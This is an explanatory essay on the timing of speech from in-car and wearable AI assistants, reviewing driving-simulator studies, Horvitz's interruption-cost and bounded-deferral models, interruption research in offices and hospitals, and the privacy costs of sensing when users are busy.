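The result is striking, but it doesn't show that the pauses were responsible. The beeps also warned the driver directly, and at the one-lane bridge these drivers went more slowly than people driving in silence. The comparison groups came from the earlier experiment, and the new participants were all psychology students. The beeps could also be confusing, and one driver wondered whether they signaled a hazard or her own mistake.

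Carmakers instead built workload managers, which estimate how busy the driver is from the car's own controls and hold back whatever can wait. Volvo introduced one in the early 2000s that monitored signals such as steering, braking and the indicators, and delayed incoming calls and less important messages when the driver seemed busy. This works well for calls, because the driver won't notice if the phone rings a few seconds late. Speech is harder to manage, because an assistant may be halfway through a sentence when the traffic changes, and then it has to stop, keep track of its place and start again in a way that makes sense.

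In *A Multimodal In-Car Dialogue System That Tracks the Driver's Attention*, Kousidis and colleagues (2014) describe a system they built that interrupted its own speech when driving needed more attention and resumed once conditions were back to normal. In a simulator, drivers drove better and took in more of what the system said than when it talked without stopping. Letting drivers restart the speech themselves, by speaking or nodding, made neither the driving nor the listening worse.

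The gain in listening means that a pause doesn't have to reduce how much the driver takes in. A driver who is busy changing lanes won't take in much of a list of restaurants anyway. But a simulator can signal difficult moments with perfect reliability, while a system in a real car has to infer them.

### What an assistant can pick up

A present-day assistant could draw on several kinds of evidence about the user, depending on the device.

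- **Vehicle data and maps.** A map can give early warning of a fixed hazard such as a bridge or a merge. It can't predict the parked car in Charlton's experiment, which pulled out when the driver was 30 metres away. At 60 km/h that is less than two seconds.
- **Gaze.** A camera facing the driver can show when the eyes leave the road. A driver can also stare straight ahead and think about something else.
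- **Motion.** Sensors in a phone or a pair of glasses can detect walking, turning and movements of the head. They may confuse a check of the blind spot with a glance at a shop window.
- **Background sound.** One of Charlton's callers heard "all sorts of clanking" and asked whether the driver had crashed. In a hospital, an alarm or a colleague's raised voice might be a better cue, because it comes while there is still something to be done.
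- **The user's own words.** A hesitation, an "oh dear" or a sentence that breaks off is available to anything with a microphone. It often comes late. "Had to concentrate then, I had to stop talking", one driver explained to a caller who had noticed nothing.

Smart glasses combine several of these for people who aren't in a car. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 products released between 2023 and 2026. Nearly all have a camera and motion sensing, but only three can also map the space around the wearer. Since the cameras face outwards, an assistant in the glasses is much like Charlton's partners at the window, with a view of the scene but not of the user's face. If the partners' trouble was that they couldn't see the driver's face, the glasses will have the same weakness. If it was the etiquette of phone calls, a designer can simply build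 an assistant that is allowed to go quiet.

A model may also have the cue and fail to act on it. It may be able to describe a slip road from a photograph, yet still read out three restaurants while the driver merges. Jung, Yoon and colleagues argue in *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) that current agents often have plenty of data but lack judgement about whether to step in. They separate the scene, which sensors can observe, from the context, which is what the scene means to the person in it. For example, the same living room can be the user's home or somebody else's. Their account is conceptual, and they had not tested it.

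### A missed bridge and a needless pause

A phone conversation in Charlton's study shows how a caller can miss a driver's cue. The two men were discussing golf as the driver approached the one-lane bridge. The caller asked about the driver's handicap. The driver said he didn't have one, then added, "That was a narrow bridge." The caller asked whether he had any handicaps. The driver replied, "I didn't see that narrow bridge."

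A voice assistant in the caller's place, working only from speech, would have had no reason to stop talking before the bridge. The driver's remark about the bridge was a clear cue, but he made it after he had passed it. An assistant that also had a map of the route could have finished its sentence earlier and not started another. The first warning sign stood about 270 metres before the bridge, which gives nearly ten seconds at 100 km/h. That is somewhat short, since drivers in the Utah tests who had been using a voice system needed about fifteen seconds for their mental workload to return to the level of a phone call.

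Suppose the same driver has been crawling through road works for twenty minutes. He is bored and asks for the football results. The map marks a hazard, he keeps braking, and his indicator is flashing for a lane closure, so every vehicle signal suggests that he is busy. The assistant stops after the first score, starts again and stops again. He can't tell whether it has lost its connection, so he looks down at the screen, which is the distraction the pause was meant to prevent. In the terms used by Jung and colleagues, the system identified the scene correctly but misjudged the context.

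Mistakes of this kind could easily outnumber correct pauses, because most driving is uneventful. If 5 minutes in every 100 are demanding, even a detector that catches 90% of that time and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest would silence the assistant correctly for 4.5 minutes and needlessly for 9.5. About two thirds of the silence would be unnecessary.

The detector is still useful, because talking through a merge can do far more harm than delivering a football score late. But a needless pause has to be only a minor inconvenience. A short tone could signal that the assistant is waiting, and the driver could resume it by saying "continue" or nodding, as in the system that Kousidis and colleagues built. Jung and colleagues also recommend letting users defer, reject or change what an agent proposes to do. Letting drivers override a pause is risky too, because they are poor judges of their own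 distraction, and some will say "continue" in the middle of a merge.

### The cost of being watched

Better recognition tends to require more monitoring of people, which Yuan and colleagues note raises privacy concerns for the wearer and for bystanders. Some glasses can already recognise faces and bring up a contact card. A nurse might accept a camera that helps an assistant keep quiet while she measures out a drug, but the patient in the bed, who is also in view, has not agreed to it.

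The driving experiments suggest that an assistant could get much of the benefit from fairly little data. Charlton's beeping phone needed only the car's position and a list of hazards. The partners at the junctions did well with part of the view. A car could detect that the driver is busy and send the assistant a single signal, "wait", without sending any video or sound to the company that runs the model. Location is sensitive too, but a navigation system already uses it.

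Detecting when the wearer needs to concentrate is harder for glasses than for cars, because a kitchen or hospital ward has no steering wheel or map of hazards. Yuan and colleagues describe designs in which a small low-power chip listens for a wake word and tracks motion while the main processor sleeps. This saves battery and could also keep the raw data on the device. But interpreting a scene takes more computing power and is still mostly done by models in the cloud, so the glasses would have to send out images of the moments when the wearer, or someone nearby, might least want to be filmed.

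A camera on the user's face is the most intrusive of these sensors, and the case for it is still weak. Gaspar, Street and colleagues showed partners the road and the face together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the face. Repeating it with only the road could do that fairly cheaply. Until then, it seems sensible to start with the map and the car's controls, and to add a face camera only if it prevents mistakes that those sources can't.

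A record of when someone is busy also shows when they are free, which would be useful to a company that wants people to talk to its product more often. A rule could let the device use the signal to delay speech but require it to delete the signal afterward, so that the company has no record to use for sales.

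## Notification systems that wait for a better moment

Whether an assistant should interrupt depends on the message as well as on how busy the user is, because some messages justify interrupting almost anyone and others aren't worth a free person's time. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began treating this as a problem in decision theory, weighing the value of telling people something against the disruption to their work. They worked mostly on office email. Their method applies fairly well to a talking assistant, but it needs numbers that are hard to get.

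### Speak, wait or stay silent

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, start from the fact that a computer is rarely certain what its user is doing. They therefore take the cost of an interruption in each state the user might be in, and weight it by the probability of that state:

expected cost = Σ (probability of the state) × (cost of interrupting in that state)

A system that can also hold a message has three scores to compare, and should choose the highest:

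- **speak now:** the message's value now, minus the expected cost of interrupting now;
- **wait:** the value that survives the delay, minus the expected cost of interrupting later;
- **stay silent:** zero.

Suppose an assistant estimates a 0.8 probability that a user is busy. Interrupting her loses 10 points if she is busy and 1 if she is free, so the expected loss from interrupting now is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The assistant has a message worth 6 points now. In a few minutes the message will be worth 5, and interrupting her will lose 1. Speaking now scores 6 − 8.2 = −2.2 and waiting scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the assistant should wait. A collision warning is worth 100 now and nothing later. It scores 100 − 8.2 = 91.8 now and 0 − 1 = −1 later, so the assistant should give it at once.

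Speaking now is better than waiting only if the delay would reduce the message's value by more than it saves in interruption. In the example, waiting saves 7.2 and the message loses only 1. Importance alone is therefore no reason to interrupt. A message worth 60 now and 59 later should also wait, because it loses the same amount. The answer is not very sensitive to the probability that the user is busy. With these numbers, the assistant should hold the first message unless that probability is below about 11%.

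The 1999 paper can score silence as zero because an unannounced email stays in the user's inbox. The value of an alert is what the user gains by hearing about the email now instead of when she next checks. If each minute of delay reduces the email's value by 2, the alert is worth 20 if she would otherwise look in ten minutes, and 2 if she would look in one. A voice assistant has no inbox unless its designers build one, such as a list on the user's phone. Without one, a message it drops may be lost.

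Suggestions that don't interrupt can still add to a user's mental workload. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly wait a few minutes for AI agents to finish a job. The interviewees wanted any help during the wait to stay in the background until they chose to use it. The researchers built a side panel that shows suggestions without pop-ups, and 16 people tried it. These participants switched away from their work less but reported a higher mental workload, partly because interpreting the suggestions took effort.

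### Guessing how busy someone is

The 1999 system used evidence that an office computer could already collect: the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, the program in use, mouse and keyboard activity, and sound in the room. It fed this evidence into a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to their likely signs and calculates the probability of each cause from the signs observed. The causes were states of attention, such as focused writing, a meeting, casual conversation or travel. The researchers built the network by hand.

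Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), trained models from data to predict the cost of an interruption. They filmed two Microsoft employees in their offices for five hours each, while software logged their computer activity, calendar, nearby conversation and whether they were facing the screen. The employees then watched the recordings and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could also say how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption at each level, such as a phone call or a pop-up. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices, trained a model for each person on 85% of them and tested it on the rest.

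| Evidence available to the model | Correct for person 1 | Correct for person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |
| Computer activity, calendar, sound and camera | 73% | 64% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Calendar, sound and camera only | 57% | 58% |
| All of it, but with the other person's model | 32% | 28% |

The personal models clearly beat guessing but were still wrong at least a quarter of the time, and even these results probably overstate their accuracy. The researchers drew person 1's test slices at random from the same recordings as the training slices, so most test slices came seconds before or after one the model had already learned from. Testing on a different day would have been harder and more realistic.

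Most of the models' improvement over guessing came from data on computer activity. An assistant in an earpiece has no keystroke data, so its situation is closer to the row with only calendar, sound and camera, where person 1's model did only four percentage points better than guessing.

Each person's model did worse than guessing when tested on the other person. A model trained on data from three people did better, at 55% and 66%, but both test subjects were among the three. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes research by Rosenthal and colleagues that also found large differences between people, some of whom don't mind interruptions at work while others find them very disruptive.

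A model of a particular user needs data about that user, and collecting it also takes the user's attention. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a system that learns by occasionally interrupting users to ask how interruptible they are. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these interruptions by training an assistant on the preferences of 1,000 simulated users before it adapts to a real one.

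### Waiting with a limit

A simpler approach, called bounded deferral, depends only on whether the user is currently busy. The system holds an alert until the user is free, but delivers it anyway if a maximum wait runs out first.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), looked at how long notifications would have to wait for a busy user to become free. They recorded 4,803 busy periods from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees defined "busy" themselves, using rules based on their computer activity and whether people were talking nearby. The average busy period lasted 43 seconds.

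The researchers treat the length of a busy period as an upper limit on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through one. This is true of any single period, but the average wait can exceed the average busy period because more messages arrive during long periods than short ones. Given their mean and their standard deviation of 52 seconds, a message arriving at a random busy moment would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is still under a minute, so their case for deferral still holds. A bigger worry is that in some of the "free" moments, the person may have been briefly switching windows in the middle of a hard problem.

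They also calculated how deferral would have affected a week of email for two of their colleagues. With a four-minute limit on deferral, the number of alerts that reached them while they were busy would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. These figures come from logs, and neither person actually had their alerts deferred, so the study doesn't show whether they would have got more done or missed anything they needed.

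Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derive the best limit. Let f(t) be the value lost by delaying a message for time t, and c the cost of interrupting a busy user, with no cost for interrupting a free one. If a busy user has a constant chance λ of becoming free in each second, the expected cost of a limit t is

W(t) = (c + f(t))e^(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds.

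The first part covers a user who is still busy at the limit and so suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers a user who becomes free at some earlier time s and suffers only the delay. Differentiating gives

W′(t) = e^(−λt)(f′(t) − λc),

so another second of waiting is worthwhile while f′(t) is less than λc. In words, the value the message loses in that second must be smaller than the chance that the user becomes free, times the interruption cost this would avoid. With busy periods averaging 43 seconds, λ is about 0.023. Taking c as 9, the gap between the busy and free costs in the earlier example, waiting makes sense while the message loses less than about 0.21 per second. The message that lost 1 over a few minutes is nowhere near that.

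Under the formula, a limit on the wait doesn't help if a message loses value at a steady rate. The system should either deliver the message immediately or wait until the user is free, however long that takes. A limit helps when the loss speeds up. For example, if a meeting starts in five minutes and is three minutes' walk away, a reminder loses little by waiting a minute or so, but after two minutes the user will be late. The best limit will usually fall shortly before the loss speeds up.

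Delivering every message when its time limit expires suits an office, where a badly timed alert mostly causes annoyance and lost time, but it is a poor default for a driver. If a lorry blocks the merge for longer than expected, the limit could expire and the assistant would start listing restaurants while the driver is still trying to merge. An in-car assistant that defers answers would be safer if it moved expired messages to a list for later, except for warnings and directions the driver needs immediately.

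A system that defers messages can also deliver several together. In the 1999 paper, Horvitz and his co-authors add up the messages' values and subtract the cost of one larger interruption. Two messages worth 5 each would not separately justify a cost of 8.2, but their combined value of 10 would justify a cost of 9. They warn that the sum is too high when the messages contain overlapping information. The cost of a spoken bundle also grows with its length, because it takes longer to hear.

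### What an interruption costs

All of this arithmetic depends on how much an interruption disrupts a busy person. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) measured how much of that disruption comes from timing alone. Fifty people did computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words or answering questions about a passage. Now and then, a window covered the task, and they had to choose a title for a news summary or decide what to do with some shares. Half of the participants got the window partway through a task, and the other half just after finishing one.

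In the mid-task group, an interruption made tasks take 3% to 27% longer, not counting the time spent on the window. Filling in a form slowed the least and counting words slowed the most. In the other group, the windows did not slow people down. The mid-task group also rated the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task, and their anxiety rose by about 12 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6 in the other group.

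The mid-task group made twice as many errors, about two per ten tasks instead of one, but they made no more errors on tasks with an interruption than on tasks without one. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people held back some attention in case another window appeared, although lingering effects of earlier interruptions could produce the same pattern. Either way, the decision rule leaves out this harm because it only counts messages the system delivers. An assistant that might speak at any moment could impair a user even while silent. Speaking only at predictable times, such as after a junction, might help.

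A task boundary isn't always a good moment to interrupt. Participants found the windows more annoying after finishing a hard task than after finishing an easy one, and one said they had wanted a break first. This fits the slow recovery of the Utah drivers. In the experiment, task boundaries were also unusually clear and people couldn't ignore the windows, so the benefit of good timing may be smaller and harder to achieve in ordinary work.

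In real offices, much of the disruption seems to come from what people do after they look away from their work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. People switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant messages. They then spent an average of nearly ten minutes on the message and whatever else caught their attention, and took another 10 to 15 minutes to properly resume the original task. In 27% of cases, they took more than two hours to resume.

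Individual times vary enormously, and a few very long absences probably account for much of the averages. Iqbal and Horvitz also could not observe the same people without alerts. All the employees they interviewed said they habitually checked email unprompted, so some would have left their work anyway. Even if alerts caused only a tenth of the roughly 20 minutes lost, holding a routine message for a minute would be worthwhile. But a driver can't stop watching the road and come back to it later, so minutes of lost work are the wrong measure for driving.

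Nurses preparing drugs are closer to the people for whom interruptions matter most. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, observed 98 nurses giving 4,271 medications in two Sydney hospitals. Interruptions occurred during 53% of these. Each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures, such as lapses in sterile technique, and 12.7% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% with no interruptions and 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses made clinical errors just as often.

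If the interruptions caused the whole difference, four of them added 2.4 percentage points to the risk of a major error, or roughly one major error for every 170 interruptions. Designers applying the rule rarely have such a concrete figure for the harm of interrupting. To justify the interruption, the average message from an assistant in a nurse's earpiece would have to be worth more than 1/170 of the harm of a major medication error.

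The figure is rough because the study was observational. The link with clinical errors held after allowing for differences between hospitals and nurses, but complicated patients could cause both more interruptions and more mistakes. One spoken sentence from an assistant may also disrupt a nurse less than a colleague's question does. Westbrook and colleagues also point out that nurses averaged about three clinical errors for every ten medications even without interruptions. To have a chance of preventing those errors, an assistant would have to speak up, for example about a wrong dose.

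### Who decides what a message is worth

The Microsoft researchers let users set many of the values, using dollar amounts in the 2003 study and sliders in the 2005 system. The sliders controlled how urgent an email had to be and how long each kind could wait, and the system forecast how many interruptions per hour would result. This allows for differences between people, but it relies on users knowing how much interruptions disrupt them. Iqbal and Horvitz concluded that employees were largely unaware of how long alerts kept them from their work. Users, like the drivers in earlier sections, may well underestimate the disruption.

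Mistaking a busy user for a free one is also worse than the reverse. In the earlier example, speaking to a busy user scores −4, while waiting scores 4. With a free user, speaking scores 5 and waiting scores 4. The first mistake loses 8 points and the second loses 1, so an unsure assistant should usually wait.

When the stakes are higher, rare situations account for most of the expected harm from interrupting. If there is a 2% chance that the user is merging onto a motorway, and interrupting then would do 1,000 units of harm, that possibility alone adds 20 to the expected harm. A model that is right 73% of the time about three levels of busyness in an office may still be very bad at distinguishing a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, and that difference determines whether the system sends a message with a benefit of 10.

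Another problem is that senders can influence the estimate of a message's value. The 1999 system estimated an email's urgency with a classifier trained on about 1,500 messages. Its estimates agreed closely with the scores one of the researchers gave 200 emails by hand (a correlation of 0.9). But some of its clues, such as priority flags and the phrase "as soon as possible", are chosen by the sender. Colleagues at Microsoft had little reason to abuse these clues, but a shop competing for a driver's attention would have an incentive to do so.

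The rule rewards false urgency in particular. Suppose the sender of the message worth 6 now and 5 later claims that it is worth 20 now and 5 later. Speaking immediately then appears to score 11.8, compared with 4 for waiting, although it really scores −2.2. Exaggerating the message's lasting importance would not have got it delivered any sooner, but this kind of exaggeration can get a worthless message delivered at the next free moment when the system should have dropped it.

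The classifier also used clues that are harder to fake, such as whether the user had replied to the sender before and where the sender stood in the organisation. It treated phrases such as "Limited offer" as signs of junk. A system could go further and lower its estimate for any sender whose "urgent" messages users regularly ignore.

That remedy is weaker when the company that makes the assistant also sends the messages, because it then estimates their value and decides what counts as the user being free. If it measures value by how often people reply, a message that starts a long conversation will score well even if the user gained nothing from it. Separate ratings from users, collected after they have finished what they were doing, would provide a check.

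## Two experiments on how much an in-car agent should say

An assistant using Horvitz's rule chooses between speaking, waiting and staying silent by assigning a number to each. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) asked 41 people to judge those choices as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. A proactive agent told them about events on the trip, and they found it much less intrusive when it held back. The BMW study by Kirmayr and colleagues, the source of the term "attention-critical", seems to conflict with that result. Its 45 participants gave an assistant a long task and preferred the version that kept talking.

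### A ride with and without commentary

The passengers in *When2Talk* wore a virtual reality headset that showed them the road, their own hands and a phone. For part of the ride they only watched the road. At other times they did a counting task on the phone that paused for advertisements, or watched a video that never paused.

Every passenger rode with two versions of the agent. The announcing version played a recorded message as soon as anything happened. The selective version used the same recordings, but the researchers had decided in advance whether it would play each one immediately, delay it by 20 seconds or skip it, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. After each event, the ride paused while the passenger rated the agent from 1 to 7. Each pair of ratings in the table lists the announcing version first.

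| Passenger's activity | Event | Selective version | Appropriate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Pedestrian crossing | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Watching the road | Road works | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Counting task with breaks | Emergency vehicle | Speaks at once | 6.05, 6.07 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Counting task with breaks | Later arrival time | Waits | 4.17, 5.20 | 3.98, 4.22 |
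| Watching a video | Blocked drop-off point | Waits | 4.05, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Watching a video | Mild slowdown | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

On average across all six events, passengers rated the selective version as much less of an interruption (2.14 against 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50), but less useful (3.71 against 4.51). They trusted its decisions about when to speak almost the same amount (4.96 against 4.95).

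These averages depend on the researchers' choice of events. The selective version stayed silent for half of them, so it was unlikely to interrupt anyone during those events. With more emergency vehicles and fewer slowdowns, the two versions would have scored much closer together.

The emergency vehicle message also gives a rough idea of how much ratings can differ even when the message and its timing are the same. Both versions played it at the same moment, yet passengers rated it as more of an interruption in the selective version (2.46 against 1.90), perhaps because speech stands out more on a quiet ride. Delaying the two other messages lowered their interruption ratings by 1.5 and 1.8 points, well beyond that difference. The delayed messages are also the fairest test of holding back, because passengers still heard every word.

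### What delay kept and silence lost

Nearly all of the lost usefulness came from the three events that the selective version never mentioned. Delaying a message made no reliable difference. A passenger can do very little with a new arrival time in the first 20 seconds, so hearing it later is about as useful. One passenger was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

Better timing explains only part of the benefit. The message about the arrival time came during a break in the counting task, when earlier research on interruptions would predict less disruption. The video had no breaks, so the message about the drop-off point still interrupted it when it came 20 seconds later. But passengers rated that message as far less of an interruption than the immediate one (2.51 against 4.34), and the experiment doesn't show why.

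A message can be useful and still not be worth hearing. During the mild slowdown, passengers watching a video found silence less useful than an announcement, but rated it much more appropriate. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a self-driving system that explains its own actions. The system's developers similarly judged that explaining minor changes of speed added little. One of its explanations for slowing down used 28 words, including "Your safety is my top priority!", to tell the passenger about a traffic light.

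The passengers in *When2Talk* were not driving, so a badly timed message could annoy them but not make them crash. An older paper, *Better Driving and Recall When In-car Information Presentation Uses Situationally-Aware Incremental Speech* (Kennington, Kousidis and colleagues, 2014), tested delay on people in a driving simulator. They listened to calendar entries from the self-interrupting speech system described in the section on passengers. With the pauses, they did as well at driving and at a memory task as when they did either one alone.

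### When silence looks like a fault

Passengers didn't rate the agent's silence about the pedestrian as any more appropriate than speech, and the agent's usefulness rating fell further than for any other event. The researchers had a sensible reason for keeping it quiet, because an announcement seems to add nothing when a passenger watching the road can see someone step out and the car give way.

Their comments help to explain this. Some passengers treated a spoken message as evidence that the car had noticed what they had. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Another trusted the agent least when it was silent, because they couldn't tell whether the car had noticed the event for the right reason. These remarks were about the silent moments in general, but the pedestrian shows the problem most clearly. When the car stops, a passenger can't tell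 whether it recognised the person in the road or failed to detect them and braked for something else, and only the first would be reassuring at the next crossing.

Other passengers thought the same silence was polite and did not want narration of things they could see through the windscreen. *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a study of pacing in conversations with AI, notes more generally that people may interpret a pause as a technical delay or as careful thought, depending heavily on context.

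In *When2Talk*, passengers who already trusted self-driving cars tended to rate the selective version as more appropriate than the announcing one, while less trusting passengers tended to favor the announcing one. The correlation was 0.79, very strong for a study of this kind. Prior trust also predicted whether the selective version gained or lost trust (0.72). Silence seems to have raised trust in some people and lowered it in others by about as much, which would explain the equal averages for trust.

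This is a problem for the decision rule in the previous section, which scores silence as zero. For a nervous passenger, saying nothing about a pedestrian should score below zero, and a designer would have to estimate how far below.

Passengers' pupils also widened more when the agent was silent. During the pedestrian event, they grew by 0.16 millimetres on average with the silent agent and shrank by 0.06 with the speaking one. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that people kept responding to events without narration. But wider pupils can also mean more mental effort. Without narration to listen to, some passengers may instead have been trying to work out whether the car had seen the pedestrian.

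The passengers were between 19 and 30 years old, and 33 of the 41 had never been in an automated vehicle. Older passengers or daily robotaxi users might interpret silence differently. Each event also had only one selective response, so no passenger heard a delayed or very short message about the pedestrian.

### Waiting for an answer

Kirmayr and colleagues instead studied the silence that follows a request. Their participants sat in a car mock-up and read requests aloud from a screen. A short request was for the fastest route to work and a McDonald's on the way. A longer one was to navigate to a Mr Bergheim, find his address in an email and plan a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%.

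The quiet version made a clicking sound and displayed "I am planning". It then said nothing until it began its answer, 18 seconds into the short request and 33 seconds into the long one. The reporting version spoke every five seconds, for instance to say that it had found Mr Bergheim in the contacts, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions finished after 26 seconds on the short request and 45 seconds on the long one.

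| Rating | Effect of reporting (d) | Share of people it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | 84% |
| Overall experience | 0.54 | 71% |
| Trust | 0.38 | 65% |
| Task load (lower is better) | −0.26 | 60% |

The effect size d is the average difference between the two versions, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person:

d = mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

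The last column converts d into the share of people who would rate the reporting version better, if the differences follow a bell curve. For a comparison like this one, d should also equal the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. Calculating d that way from the paper's t values gives effects of 1.14, 0.49, 0.31 and −0.33, so the gains in trust and load are about equally small.

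People clearly perceived the reporting version as faster, rating its speed more than a point higher on a 7-point scale, although it took exactly as long. The gain in trust is much less certain, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.60 points.

The lower task load is the most surprising result, because the reporting version interrupted people more often and said more. In the script for the long request, it spoke about 75 words in seven turns, compared with 50 words in one turn for the quiet version. Kirmayr and colleagues had predicted this would raise the load.

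But most of the drop was in frustration. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not change reliably. The wait probably annoyed people less, which is a benefit, but it is little evidence of how much capacity they had left for the road. Self-reported load is also a weak measure of spare capacity, as the drivers' ratings in the Gemini study showed.

The driving task was also very unlike real driving. The steering wheel in the mock-up didn't work, and participants kept a drifting car in its lane by clicking a mouse. Load ratings were not reliably higher with this task than without it, which suggests that the task was easy or that the ratings were insensitive. All four outcomes were opinions, so the study doesn't show whether the updates made anyone drive worse.

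Kirmayr and colleagues defend frequent updates with an analogy to the guidelines on single glances at screens in cars. They compare a long answer to one long glance and a series of updates to several short ones. A participant made a similar point about the long answer, saying that "a complete dump is harder to absorb". The analogy works if drivers recover between updates as they do between glances, which isn't obvious when updates come every five seconds. The Utah drivers took much longer than that to recover from a voice task. Hearing that the assistant has found an address is easier than using a 2015 voice menu, so drivers may well recover faster, but the BMW study did not measure recovery.

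### Why one silence annoyed people and the other didn't

The length of the silence can't explain why the two studies had different results. Passengers in *When2Talk* approved when the agent held a message for 20 seconds, but the BMW participants disliked an 18-second silence and disliked a 33-second silence even more.

The important difference seems to be whether the person is waiting to hear something. A passenger watching a video doesn't know there is a message about the arrival time, so holding it back does no harm. The BMW participants knew an answer was coming but, as the seconds passed, couldn't tell whether the assistant was making progress, was looking for the wrong Mr Bergheim or had stopped working. An unrequested announcement takes attention from something else, but someone waiting for an answer is already giving the wait some of their attention. A progress report may even free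 some of it by saving them from checking the screen.

The pedestrian example also fits this account. The passengers hadn't asked the car anything aloud, but those who doubted it were waiting to learn whether it had detected the pedestrian. An assistant would therefore do better to decide when to speak based on what the user is waiting to find out than on who spoke first.

Another possible explanation is that the passengers in *When2Talk* were watching a video, whereas steering with a mouse left the BMW participants' hearing free. By Wickens's theory, speech should interfere more with the video. Kirmayr and colleagues also warn that updates may interfere when both activities use the same channel. Some of their participants said they would prefer one condensed summary while music or a podcast was playing, but others wanted the updates regardless.

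An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people wait for a requested answer while they watch a video. To assess safety, it would also need real demands from traffic and a measure such as the DRT. Fredriksson, Yaici and colleagues (2026) describe a platform for this kind of work in *Vanishing point of attention*. It connects CARLA, the driving simulator used in *When2Talk*, to software that reasons about the surrounding scene in real time. They built it because current in-car agents treat all dialogue alike, however hard the driving is.

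### A few words to fill the gap

An assistant can also give a brief acknowledgement instead of a full report or silence. One passenger in *When2Talk* said that "a short acknowledgment is enough for me", and others suggested confirming an important event at once and leaving the details for later. On the slip road, the assistant could say "One moment" and tell the driver about the restaurant once the car has merged.

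A driver who hears "One moment" knows that the assistant heard something, but not whether it understood the request. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that people need to know both, and they expect phrases such as "working on it" to help less than updates with some content. "Restaurants near the hotel, after the merge" would cover both in seven words and let the driver know when to expect an answer. The timing may matter most, because a driver who knows the silence is deliberate has less reason to look at the screen.

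The BMW study didn't test a spoken acknowledgement on its own, so it can't show how well this would work. The nearest evidence is in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), in which people talked to nine characters in a virtual shop, hotel and museum. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. Some filled the gap with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the longer waits feel shorter but did not improve people's overall impression of the conversation. A loading icon with a sound didn't help at all.

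The quiet assistant in the BMW study gave users a click and a line of text, much like the icon and sound that failed in virtual reality. The reporting version may therefore have outperformed only a weak form of acknowledgement. A good spoken acknowledgement might have closed part of the gap with far fewer than 75 words. But 6.5 seconds is a short wait compared with 33, and a single "Hmm" is unlikely to reassure anyone for half a minute.

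An assistant can also signal its state with light, which adds no speech. In a laboratory test for *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 18 of 24 people preferred an assistant that used ambient colour for this over one with conventional visual feedback or none. The result measures preference, and a driver in a difficult merge might still miss the colour or look towards it.

An acknowledgement also has to be true. If an agent says "I see the pedestrian", the passenger will take it as evidence about what the car has detected, but it is evidence only if the message depends on what the car has detected. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has put Google's Gemini into its new vehicles as a voice assistant. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant is separate from the system that drives and has no access to live driving data. It therefore could not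 honestly tell a nervous passenger that the car has seen a pedestrian.

### Saying less as trust grows

After the BMW experiment, the researchers asked participants how an assistant should behave over months of use. Most wanted it to start out detailed and say less once it had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less", one said. They also wanted it to remember their earlier choices so that it could ask fewer questions.

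Participants wanted the detail back when a request was new or ambiguous, or when a mistake would be costly. Several were happy for the assistant to pick a McDonald's without discussion, but expected it to check before contacting anyone or sending an email. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate how much trust it has earned from how often the user accepts, corrects or interrupts it. The risk is that a user who no longer hears the steps is less likely to catch a mistake. A good record of choosing restaurants is also weak evidence that the assistant will find the right address in an email.

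High stakes and heavy traffic can also require opposite behavior from the assistant. Suppose a driver merging from the slip road asks it to email a client. The email is important enough to read back before sending, but the driver needs silence while merging. The assistant can hold the email until the road is clear and then read it back in full. The client gets the email a minute later, which is better than shortening the check.

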